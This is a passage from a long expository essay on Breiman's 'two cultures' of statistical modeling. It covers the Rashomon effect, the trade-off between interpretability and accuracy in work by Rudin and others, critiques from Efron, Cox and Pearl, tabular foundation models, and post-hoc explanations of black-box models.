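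A second project for the agency went better. The agency had the chemical structures and mass spectra of 30,000 compounds. A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments a molecule breaks into, and the agency wanted to use it to tell whether a compound contained chlorine. The standard methods were hard to apply because spectra vary in length. Breiman looked up how chlorine shows up in a spectrum, turned this information into 1,500 yes-or-no questions and grew a decision tree from them. The tree was right for 95% of the test compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without, out of 5,000 in total. An algorithmic model may therefore contain a good deal of subject knowledge. When Breiman described the method to a prominent statistician at Berkeley, the first response was "What's the model for the data?"

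### From the model to nature

Conclusions drawn from a fitted model's coefficients are about the model, and they apply to nature only as far as the model resembles it. Breiman thought that statisticians often forgot this. One of his examples is a study of sex discrimination at a university that modeled salary as a linear function of gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the linear equation was correct. If, for instance, pay rises steeply only for the most published professors, and men and women differ in how much they publish, the gender coefficient can include some of the effect of publishing that the linear equation misses.

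Breiman argued that the checks of fit classical statisticians use to defend their models can miss a wrong model. In his simulation, the output depended on seven inputs, and he controlled how far the relationship departed from a straight line. The standard tests did not reject the linear model until the departure was extreme. To explain this, he cited a theoretical result by Peter Bickel, Ya'acov Ritov and Thomas Stoker that a test for every kind of misfit at once has little power to detect any particular kind.

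A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Seven inputs have 28 squares and pairwise products, and 84 more terms of the third degree. Suppose one of these 112 terms belongs in the equation, and its coefficient is three standard errors from zero. A 5% test of that term alone would detect it about 85% of the time, but a 5% test of all 112 terms together would detect it only about 15% of the time, because the other 111 terms add noise.

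Residual plots don't solve the problem. According to Breiman, William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a seminar in 1993 that the method could not reveal a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. Once an analyst has revised the equation to suit the data, the usual tests no longer apply.

Many models will therefore pass the checks, and they may differ on which inputs matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs out of thirty, and usually many of the resulting regression equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. He also found the effect in a small neural network, which he trained 100 times on the same three-input data, starting from different random values. The runs produced 32 different solutions with about the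 same test error.

A check of fit only passes or fails a model, so it cannot rank the models that pass. Breiman proposed judging models by their test error instead, because it can rank them.

This is a good answer to weak tests, but only a partial answer to the Rashomon effect. The 32 networks had nearly equal test errors, so comparing them on a test set would not have singled one out either. A test set can rule out models that predict badly, but it does not resolve the disagreement among those that predict well. Breiman suggested combining the competing models. In a study of toxic chemicals that he cites, the analysts fitted many four-input logistic regressions to resampled versions of the data and pooled them. The pooled model was significantly more accurate than a single four-input equation and changed less when the data changed, but it was no longer a short equation.

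### Forests against single trees

The same trade appears in the comparison of decision trees with random forests, both of which Breiman helped to develop. These are some of his error rates on cases that the models had not seen:

| Task | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
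| Diagnosing breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diagnosing diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

On the letters data, the forest made about 170 mistakes in 5,000 test cases and the tree about 620, so chance cannot explain the difference. On the diabetes data, the forest was barely more accurate than the tree.

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One of its questions was whether the case came from a certain district, and he later heard a judge say he had always known that the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow the votes of a hundred trees. He argued that the most accurate predictors are generally not simple or easy to interpret, and he called this conflict the Occam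 dilemma.

Bruce Hoadley, another commentator, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, disagreed. On the same test data, a simple additive scorecard he had built slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered such cases exceptions. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that the Rashomon effect largely removes the Occam dilemma, because a large set of equally good models is likely to include a simple one.

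Breiman denied that analysts must choose between accuracy and interpretability. He argued that an analyst wants reliable information about how the inputs relate to the output, and that a readable model is only one way to get it. The analyst can instead build the most accurate model available and then run experiments on it to find out which inputs it depends on.

### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The data have 19 inputs, which he refers to only by number. To estimate each error rate, he left a random tenth of the patients out of the fitting, tested the model on them, and averaged the results of 100 such runs. The last column converts his percentages into numbers of patients.

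| Method | Error | Patients misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting survival for everybody | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 inputs | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression, inputs 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression, input 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Random forest, input 12 | 14.3% | 22 |
| Random forest, all 19 inputs | 12.3% | 19 |

To find the important inputs in the logistic regression, Breiman divided each coefficient by its standard error, as most analysts do. Inputs 7 and 11 had the largest ratios, but an equation with only those two predicted less accurately than assuming that everyone survived.

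For the forest he used a different measure. Each tree in a forest grows from a random resample of the patients, which leaves some of them out. He shuffled the values of one input among the left-out patients, ran them through the tree again and counted how many more mistakes it made. If shuffling an input adds no mistakes, the forest hardly relies on it. Inputs 12 and 17 scored highest by this measure. A forest that used either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better. He concluded that one of the two provides nearly all the predictive power.

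The public description of the data identifies input 12 as ascites, which is fluid in the abdomen, and input 17 as albumin, a protein that the liver makes. A shortage of albumin contributes to ascites, so a doctor would expect the two to be related, and in the data they are highly correlated.

Breiman took the example to show that the more accurate model also gives more reliable information, but the evidence for this is thin. The forest classified about eight more patients correctly than the full logistic regression did, and the 100 runs don't make up for the small sample because they reused the same 155 people. How strongly a gap of eight patients favors the forest depends on how often the two methods disagreed, which Breiman doesn't report. If they disagreed on twenty patients and the forest was right on fourteen of them, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 patients, and the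 gap could still be due to chance.

The table also suggests that the linear form of the logistic regression was not its main weakness. With input 12 alone it did better than with all nineteen, and it came within about two patients of a forest using the same input. Its trouble was probably overfitting, since it had to estimate twenty parameters from 155 cases. (The single-input figures are slightly flattering to both methods, because the analysis that picked out input 12 had used all the patients.)

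The forest pointed to a better input than the regression coefficients did, but its measure of importance has since lost support. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, advise against it because shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates patients unlike any in the data, such as people with severe ascites and perfect albumin. The measure partly reflects how the forest behaves on such cases, and it tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs. This criticism does not apply to the single-input results for inputs 12 and 17, which do not depend on shuffling.

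Mentch and Hooker prefer to shuffle or replace the input in the training data, rebuild the forest and see whether it predicts worse. A rebuilt forest could use albumin in place of ascites, or the reverse, so this method might find neither of them important. Breiman knew that deleting one of the pair would make little difference, and he considered it a merit of his measure that it found both. His measure identifies the inputs that a forest uses, whereas rebuilding the forest identifies those that other inputs cannot replace.

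### Efron's correction and his two rules

Efron had worked on the hepatitis data himself. In 1983 he and Persi Diaconis drew 500 bootstrap samples, each made by picking 155 patients at random with replacement, and repeated the selection of inputs on each one. None of the four inputs selected in the original medical study was selected in more than 60% of the samples, so they warned against taking the selection seriously. Breiman thought this happened because inputs 12 and 17 stand in for each other, so the procedure tends to leave out one when it selects the other, and neither can be selected very often. It selected one or the other in seven of the ten samples listed in the 1983 article.

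Efron replied with the figures for the full set of samples. Input 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of them, but input 19, which the forest had not singled out, appeared in 59% by itself. He asked in what sense any of the three was important. In his rejoinder, Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him for some time and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

Efron wrote that Breiman's paper looked at first glance like "an argument against parsimony and scientific insight", and that it still did at second glance. He offered two rules for reading reports of new algorithms. The first is that new methods always look better than old ones. Honest comparisons are very difficult because researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method than the new one. The hepatitis example fits this rule, since nobody would recommend a logistic regression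 with all nineteen inputs for so few patients. The second rule is that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones. Statisticians can easily check how efficient a logistic regression is, but finding the limits of a support vector machine takes serious work.

Efron also thought that prediction alone is seldom enough. A post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but Peter Gregory, the doctor who collected the hepatitis data, also wanted to understand the disease. Efron wrote that the ultimate purpose of most statistical studies is to identify causes. He added that estimation and testing are a form of prediction. If drug A beats drug B in a sample of twenty patients, statisticians use the test to predict whether it would still do so among all possible patients.

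Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones. Physicists, he said, accepted general relativity even though its equations are harder than Newton's, and extracted what information they could from it. To those suspicious of new methods, he replied that he had gone to his first neural-network conference in 1992 as a sceptic and that the test errors had convinced him.

The comparison with physics is weak. The equations of general relativity are difficult, but they are short, a physicist can derive consequences from them, and they apply to planets that nobody used in fitting them. A random forest grown on 155 patients has none of these properties. Breiman's better argument was that a model hardly more accurate than guessing the same outcome for every patient deserves little trust about causes. The full logistic regression classified five more patients correctly than that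 constant guess, and an analyst who looked only at its coefficients would not have known this.

### Cox's objection and how much Breiman conceded

Cox disagreed more deeply, writing in his comment on Breiman that he would start from a question or a scientific hypothesis rather than from data. He thought the analyst should then ask exactly what the data mean, how people came to be in the sample, how large the measurement errors are and why some values are missing. He suspected that poor data and study design weaken conclusions more often than poor analysis does.

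Another of Breiman's examples later turned out to support this. He used the blood tests of 345 people and treated a column with two values as the severity of their liver disease. Using a random forest, he then found two distinct groups among the severe cases, one with high scores on three of the blood tests and one with low scores. The UCI repository, which supplied the data, now warns that many researchers have misread this column. The people who compiled the data had added the column to split the records into a training set and a test set, and the data do not record who had a liver disorder. The forest's error rate of 28% did not reveal the mistake.

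Cox's main objection was that a test set measures prediction only for cases like those already observed, while people often need predictions for quite different conditions. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may be best when future cases closely resemble past ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. His examples of predictions for different conditions were the future course of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in Britain, where the epidemic had only begun, and the effect on cancer in the United States of using 10% fewer medical X-rays. No data exist for the United States with that reduction, so there is no test set for the X-ray prediction. A forecaster needs some understanding of the process to estimate the risk from people who received known doses, often much larger ones, assume how it changes with the dose, and calculate the effect of the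 reduction.

Breiman quoted this passage and wrote "I agree". He said that if data are scarce and someone must decide on a policy, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He also accepted data models where the science is known well enough to determine everything but the parameters.

After this concession, they disagreed mostly about which problems are typical. Cox called Breiman's account of mainstream statistics a caricature. He preferred models tied closely to the subject, used significance tests only as rough guides and distrusted automatic selection of variables. Breiman had complained that medical journals treated Cox's survival model as compulsory. Cox pointed out that his original paper, often cited but seldom read, had compared several alternatives.

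Breiman replied that Cox was describing the practice of a few experts. He guessed that people who run standard software on their data outnumber these experts by a hundred to one, and said they need tools that work without an expert's judgement. He also checked the applications in the book where Cox and Wermuth set out their requirements for a model. The first was a study of 68 diabetes patients with seven inputs. Its equation had an *R*² of 0.34, which Cox and Wermuth considered reasonably large for the field. (With so few patients, seven useless inputs would be expected to give an *R*² of about 0.10.) The book gave no estimate of predictive accuracy for this example or the other three. Breiman added that geneticists were measuring thousands of genes at a time and astronomers had records of two billion objects, and that starting from a formal model was not tenable for problems like these.

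Cox had the stronger argument about what a test score can support, and Breiman hardly contested it. But Breiman was more convincing about practice, because Cox did not explain in his comment why an analyst with suitable data should leave out the test error.

### The dispute after twenty years

Statisticians have since come to accept that last point. Mentch and Hooker report that test error and cross-validation are now commonplace in statistical publications, and that their students wonder why anyone found Breiman's 2001 paper controversial. Helland (2026), in *Philosophical foundations of statistics*, agrees that machine learning has moved the field closer to Breiman's goal. The change is less complete in the natural and social sciences. Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling: the three cultures*, find that data models are still the normal practice there because scientists use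 them to test hypotheses derived from theories.

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about the success of algorithms, but he doubted more than ever that their success reveals which inputs matter. His evidence came from 102 men, 52 of them with prostate cancer, for whom researchers had measured the activity of 6,033 genes. A random forest trained on half the men made one mistake on the other 51. Efron deleted the 348 genes it had used and grew a new forest, which used 364 other genes and made no mistakes. He deleted those too, and the next forest made one mistake.

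This is the Rashomon effect on a large scale, and it weakens the claim that accurate models provide reliable information. Breiman had offered a forest's ranking of 4,682 genes in lymphoma patients as an example of such information. In Efron's data, a scientist who used such a ranking to choose genes for further study would have got completely different lists from the two forests, and the test errors gave no reason to prefer either. Efron's explanation is that very many genes are weakly related to the disease, and that a forest can predict well from almost any large selection of them.

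He also showed why test error is poor at distinguishing between estimates. With 25 observations from a normal distribution, the median's squared error as an estimate of the centre is on average 57% larger than the mean's. But when each is used to predict the next observation, the median's squared error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from noise in the new observation.

The random forest made one mistake on the test set when Efron divided the men at random, but 12 when he trained it on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on the rest. He suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men in order of their numbers and that their laboratory methods had changed slightly during that time.

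Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, made Cox's point more generally. Cross-validation assumes that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. Kass finds this reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where researchers trust a result when it holds up in different laboratories, with different instruments and sometimes in different species.

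Kass also rejected the first step of the original argument, which treats a model as a claim about the mechanism that produced the data. Almost no model can meet that standard. For Kass, a model describes the regularities and variation in the data well enough for some purpose, and the analyst must look for ways it fails. His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of the *Federalist* papers, twelve of which either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. They modelled each man's use of 165 selected words as a random process, although nobody thinks writers choose words that way. They then checked whether a few words had dominated the result, whether correlations between words could have distorted it and whether simpler methods agreed. The evidence favoured Madison for all twelve papers, decisively for ten.

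This is a fair defence of careful modelling, but it answers only part of the complaint. Mosteller and Wallace needed a book for their checks, and Kass accepts that few studies can be so thorough. Using a test set to catch a bad model takes much less work.

Miller, Foti and Fox (2021), in *Breiman's two cultures*, argue that the division into two cultures leaves out mechanistic models, which scientists derive from theory, such as the equations for how an infection spreads or how the body absorbs sugar. In their example, they wanted to forecast how blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes would change if a patient took a different dose of insulin or ate at a different time. A standard time-series model and a neural network both often gave absurd answers, such as a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin. A likely reason is that patients take insulin when they are about to eat,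 so insulin doses and rises in glucose occur together in the records.

A simulator built from physiology got the direction of the effect right but was too rigid for daily life, where people forget to log meals and their response to insulin varies with the time of day. Miller and colleagues therefore combined the three kinds of model. They kept the simulator's equations, let its parameters drift over time according to a simple linear model, and used a neural network to convert the drift into physiological quantities. They caution that knowing a mechanism does not guarantee a good model. A well-known model of Covid-19 used standard epidemic equations, but a later simulation study found it too flexible to separate the effects of school closures and other measures.

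Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal inference, thinks Breiman's division of statistical modeling into two cultures missed the most important distinction, which is between describing data and identifying causes. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Pearl (2020) argues that both cultures only describe data, one with readable models and the other with unreadable ones. A readable model such as a regression equation may look causal, but nothing in the data justifies reading it that way. Saying what would happen if doctors changed a treatment requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

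Pearl nevertheless credits Breiman with a lasting idea, the separation of fitting from interpretation. Pearl says that once analysts have used a causal model to determine which quantities to estimate, they can safely leave the estimation to an algorithm that cannot be interpreted.

A simulation by Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, suggests that "safely" is too strong. They generated data in which a treatment had a known average effect and its assignment depended only on measured inputs, so the causal assumptions were true. Random forests predicted the outcomes and who would receive the treatment. A standard formula, designed to tolerate errors in either set of predictions, then combined them into an estimate of the effect with a 95% confidence interval. The table shows how often the interval contained the true effect.

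| Inputs | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 6,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 89.5% | 94% |
| 20 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 200 | 18.5% | 7% | 0.1% |

(The last row comes from a second design, in which only a few of the inputs mattered.) The method worked with two inputs once there was enough data, but with 200, more data made it worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Bradic and Zhu, whose comment includes a section titled "Breiman was right", could not explain the failure. A test set would not have exposed it, because each case shows the outcome either with the treatment or without it, so the difference between the two is never observed.

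## Whether accurate models have to be hard to interpret

Breiman believed that the most accurate predictors are usually too complex to read, and one argument supports him. Readable models, such as short equations and small trees, are only some of the models an analyst could use, so restricting the choice to them can reduce the best achievable accuracy but cannot improve it.

The argument doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, and the loss may be zero. It also compares the best models that exist, whereas an analyst has to choose one using a limited sample. In the earlier example with ten points, the class of degree-nine polynomials contained the true rule, yet the fitted polynomial predicted far worse than the straight line.

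Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many important decisions, using an interpretable model sacrifices almost no accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from a Florida county, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts that may draw on more than a hundred facts about a person.

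Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the readable models of his time were poor. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she points out that his tree-growing method, CART, picks the best question at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss the best tree. Suppose the output is "yes" when exactly one of two unrelated facts is true, and each fact is true half the time. Neither question improves the prediction by itself, so CART has no basis for starting with either, although a tree that uses both is always right. Computers can now search over whole trees and often find a small, accurate one in seconds or minutes.

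She also considers linear equations too rigid. A linear equation for the risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount with every year of age, while the real risk falls and then levels off. A generalized additive model allows this by giving each input its own curve and adding up the results:

$$\text{score} = f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{prior offences}) + \dots$$

A person can still read the curves one at a time.

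### From many good models to a simple one

Better search methods explain how one might find an accurate readable model, but not why one should exist. For this, Rudin relies on the Rashomon effect. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class *H* as all its models that do nearly as well as the best one on the training data:

$$\{f\in H:\ \text{training error}(f)\le \min_{g\in H}\text{training error}(g)+\theta\}$$

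The analyst chooses the tolerance θ. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

The simplest version of the argument treats the simple, readable models as a random sample of the class *H*. Suppose *H* has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1% of the models were good, *H* would need 5,156 simple models for the chance to be that low.

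Real ratios are far too small for this version to work. Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated them on 38 public data sets, using trees up to seven questions deep, and the ratios they call large were around one good tree in 10³⁹. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are fewer than a trillion trees that ask at most three questions about a case. A random sample of that many trees would almost certainly contain no good ones. If small trees predict well on such data, they must be good far more often than trees chosen at random.

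The other version of the argument therefore assumes, instead of randomness, that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ of it, where distance measures how much their predictions differ. A ball of radius δ is the set of all models within δ of a central one. If ten non-overlapping balls fit inside the set of good models, each contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of its centre, and that model is good because everything in the ball is. There are then at least ten simple and accurate models. The proof also requires a loss that changes smoothly between similar models.

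The answer then depends on whether simple models can come close to complex ones. Approximation theory gives a partial answer. If a prediction varies smoothly with one input, an analyst can replace the curve with a staircase, and doubling the number of steps halves the error. With *d* inputs, halving the error can take 2ᵈ times as many steps. For the eleven facts about the heart patients, that is 2,048 times as many. A short tree can therefore approximate a model that mainly uses two or three inputs, but it may poorly approximate one that combines all eleven, unless that model has some special structure, such as a sum of separate curves.

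Semenova, Rudin and Parr accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify, so they looked for indirect evidence. They ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, on the 38 data sets. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the accuracies of all five methods were within about five percentage points of each other. The methods sometimes also had similar accuracy when the measured ratio was small. An analyst who gets similar accuracy from very different methods therefore has a reason to look for a simple model, but may not find one.

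Five percentage points is also a large tolerance. Breiman had in mind models whose errors were within 1% of the lowest. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, a model that is five points less accurate makes 500 more mistakes.

### How noise produces good models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that so many data sets have many good models because the outputs are noisy. Suppose, for example, that one model errs on 10% of cases and another on 15%, and somebody then flips 20% of the labels at random. The first model is now wrong on 26% of cases and the second on 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so it takes nearly three times as many test cases to tell which model is better.

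They argue that noise leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. For the first model above, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Training error then becomes a less reliable guide to expected error, so flexible models overfit more. An analyst who sees the overfitting in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class comes close to the best, and by the closeness argument some even simpler model probably does too.

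The evidence for these steps is partly mathematical and partly experimental. Semenova and colleagues prove that randomly flipping labels increases the variance. When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. On fourteen data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell steadily as they let the trees grow from one level to seven. They prove that the ratio must fall for trees under certain conditions, one of which is that every final branch of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong. They also flipped up to a quarter of the labels in twelve data sets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on such experiments.

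In the third step, the analyst gives up complex models because the sample is too small and noisy to support them, so the truth could still be very complex. With a hundred times as many cases, the same analyst might find that a complex model predicts better. Whether a readable model is less accurate than a complex one therefore depends on the size of the data set as well as on the subject.

### Noisy problems and problems with nearly certain labels

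Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Whether a prisoner will reoffend, for example, depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as finding a job. In other problems, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, the inputs determine the answer. She places image recognition and language in this second group, and agrees that enormous neural networks dominate both.

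If a complicated rule determines the labels without any noise, few models will be nearly as accurate as the best one, and the Rashomon argument, which depends on there being many such models, does not apply. Breiman's error rates for trees and forests fit this pattern. The forest was much more accurate than the tree on printed letters, where the right answer is nearly always clear, but only slightly more accurate on diabetes.

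Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe recognizing the handwritten digits in MNIST as a problem with little noise on which almost any method does well, because the digits look so different from one another. But on a 1999 list of MNIST results, the linear classifier made about seventeen times as many mistakes as the best entry, a difference that would matter to a post office sorting mail.

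Noise also depends on what has been recorded. Eleven facts about a heart patient leave much of the outcome uncertain, while a scan may show beyond doubt whether there is a tumour. Medicine is therefore too broad a category for deciding whether to require a readable model. Rudin and colleagues recommend readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, but allow exceptions where a model is always right, where nobody needs an explanation, or where there is no practical way to build a readable one.

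### Loans and manholes

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants for a contest in explaining black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organizers believed that no model for these data could be both interpretable and accurate. The task was to predict from 23 facts about each applicant's credit history whether they would default. These are the average results on ten test sets:

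| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The additive model at the bottom is readable because it sorts the inputs into groups, such as late payments, computes a small score for each group and combines the scores. A tree with only seven final branches, found in eight seconds, was right about 72% of the time. An additive model with eleven inputs was right 72.3% of the time.

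Most scores varied by two or three points from one test set to another, so the order in the table means little. But the table does show that none of the black boxes had a visible advantage. Efron's warning that new methods always look better than old ones applies to Rudin too, since she helped develop the top-scoring model. However, logistic regression, an old method, did almost as well.

These models were about equally accurate but relied on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much the loss increased. The boosted trees relied most on a credit score from an outside company, and scrambling it raised their loss by 18%. Logistic regression relied most on how much of their credit limit applicants had used, and scrambling that input raised its loss by 23%. The two-layer model ignored that input and relied most on the number of recent credit enquiries.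 Scrambling has the weakness with correlated inputs that Mentch and Hooker described, but the differences between the models are large. A bank can learn from the two-layer model how its own decisions are made, but not which facts about applicants matter for default, since another accurate and readable model relies on different facts.

Rudin sees having several good models as an advantage because experts can use their own knowledge to choose among them. Her group has written programs that list every good small tree for a data set. For one set of criminal records, the list has 1,365 trees. An expert who sees a suspicious pattern in one tree, like the low risk for asthma patients in the pneumonia model, may find an equally accurate tree without it. A program that returns a single model would have to run again with a new constraint each time the expert objected.

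Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, which power engineers could read. Their comments helped her team correct the data and restate the problem.

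### The Fragile Families Challenge

Rudin chose most of her own examples, so a contest in which others tried to beat a simple model provides more independent evidence. Matthew Salganik and colleagues organized one and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used a study that had followed American children from birth, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on half the families, and the organizers kept the final test cases hidden.

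The organizers compared the 160 teams' predictions with a regression on four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome being predicted, or a similar measure, recorded when the child was nine. Many teams used complex machine-learning methods, but even the best predictions were only slightly better than the regression's.

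The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. The best *R*² on the test cases was about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be if one predicted the average for everyone, and an *R*² of 0.05 means that it is only 2.5% smaller. The teams mostly made bad predictions for the same families.

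This is what one would expect of a noisy problem if Rudin is right. But the contestants had only about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so they had little chance of detecting complicated patterns even if there were any. Complex methods gained almost nothing from these data, but there may still be more to know about a child's future than four variables contain.

### Pretrained networks for tables

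Rudin wrote in July 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". By then, Noah Hollmann and colleagues had built a network that did very well on tabular data, the kind of data for which she most often recommends interpretable models. They describe it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025).

Before giving their network, TabPFN, any real data, they trained it on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a different random process. It learned to predict missing outputs from the rest of the table. A user then gives it a whole training table along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without any further fitting. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the earlier methods in their comparison. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest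 earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

The noise argument doesn't rule this out. It assumes an analyst with one small, noisy sample, who has to choose a simple class of models to avoid overfitting. TabPFN has another protection because it learned from artificial tables which patterns are likely in a table and which are probably noise. It can use a complicated pattern when the evidence is strong and otherwise stay close to a simple one. Its training supplies information that the sample lacks, as the geometry of a cone did in the cherry-tree example.

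It is harder to say how much less accurate a readable model is than TabPFN. Hollmann and colleagues rescaled the scores on each data set so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On this scale, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and the best competing method with default settings averaged 0.752. If the original scores on a data set ranged only from 0.79 to 0.81, a gap of that size would be less than 0.004 on the original scale. The comparison included linear models and boosted trees, but not the optimized small trees that Rudin recommends.

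A successor, TabPFN-2.5, came out in November 2025 and accepts tables of up to 50,000 rows. Its developers report that it beat XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on every small or medium-sized classification table they tried, with XGBoost at its default settings. Such consistent wins are hard to reconcile with the claim that no method can do better than another on tables. But a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the gains, so the results are compatible with the more modest claim that the difference is often too small to matter.

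Rudin and colleagues suggest a way to settle the question for a particular data set. The analyst first measures how accurate black boxes are, then tries to match that accuracy with modern readable methods. A pretrained network makes the black-box accuracy harder to match. Any gap that remains on held-out cases is the accuracy lost by using a readable model, and the user can decide whether readability is worth that loss.

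### Explanations added after training

Many organizations keep the black box and add an explanation. One common method takes a single case, changes its inputs slightly many times, records the black box's predictions and fits a small linear equation to those predictions. Another divides the prediction among the inputs according to how much adding each one changes it, averaged over all possible orders of adding them. A bank can then tell a loan applicant which facts counted most against them. Neither method reduces accuracy, because the original model still makes the predictions.

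Rudin objects that such explanations can misdescribe the model. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. If a small tree agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, then for the other 10% it explains a decision the bank did not make. Even when the two agree on a decision, they may base it on different facts. Rudin and colleagues add that an accurate explanation, such as "Factors A and B are important in our decision", can be too incomplete to be useful, and that the person who receives an explanation cannot judge its quality.

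The Rashomon argument does not apply when a simple model has to imitate a complex one. A simple model can match a complex one at predicting real outcomes because noise limits the accuracy of both. The complex model's predictions contain no noise, since the same inputs always produce the same prediction. Imitating them is therefore a problem of the second kind, like recognizing a chair, and simplifying the imitation will generally make it less accurate.

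The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that a false description can still give understanding. Scientists often use such idealizations. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. On this view, a simplified account of a black box is acceptable if it captures what matters for its purpose. Lipton had similarly argued that we find people's explanations of their own decisions useful even though they may not describe how those decisions were made.

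Fleisher is right that an explanation can be false and still be worth something. But physicists know from comparisons with real gases roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressure. A rejected applicant doesn't know when the bank's explanation fails. Fleisher's reply works best for developers, who can change the inputs and check whether the black box responds as the explanation implies.

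Because of the Rashomon effect, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model gives only limited information about the world. *Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that another nearly optimal model may give different importance to the inputs.

### Looking inside large neural networks

Nobody has a readable model with abilities similar to those of language models with billions of parameters, so researchers have tried to work out what the trained networks are doing. Their most ambitious aim was to break a network down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce its behaviour, which would have made an accurate model readable.

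Two leading teams have moved away from this aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. A complete account of a network's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

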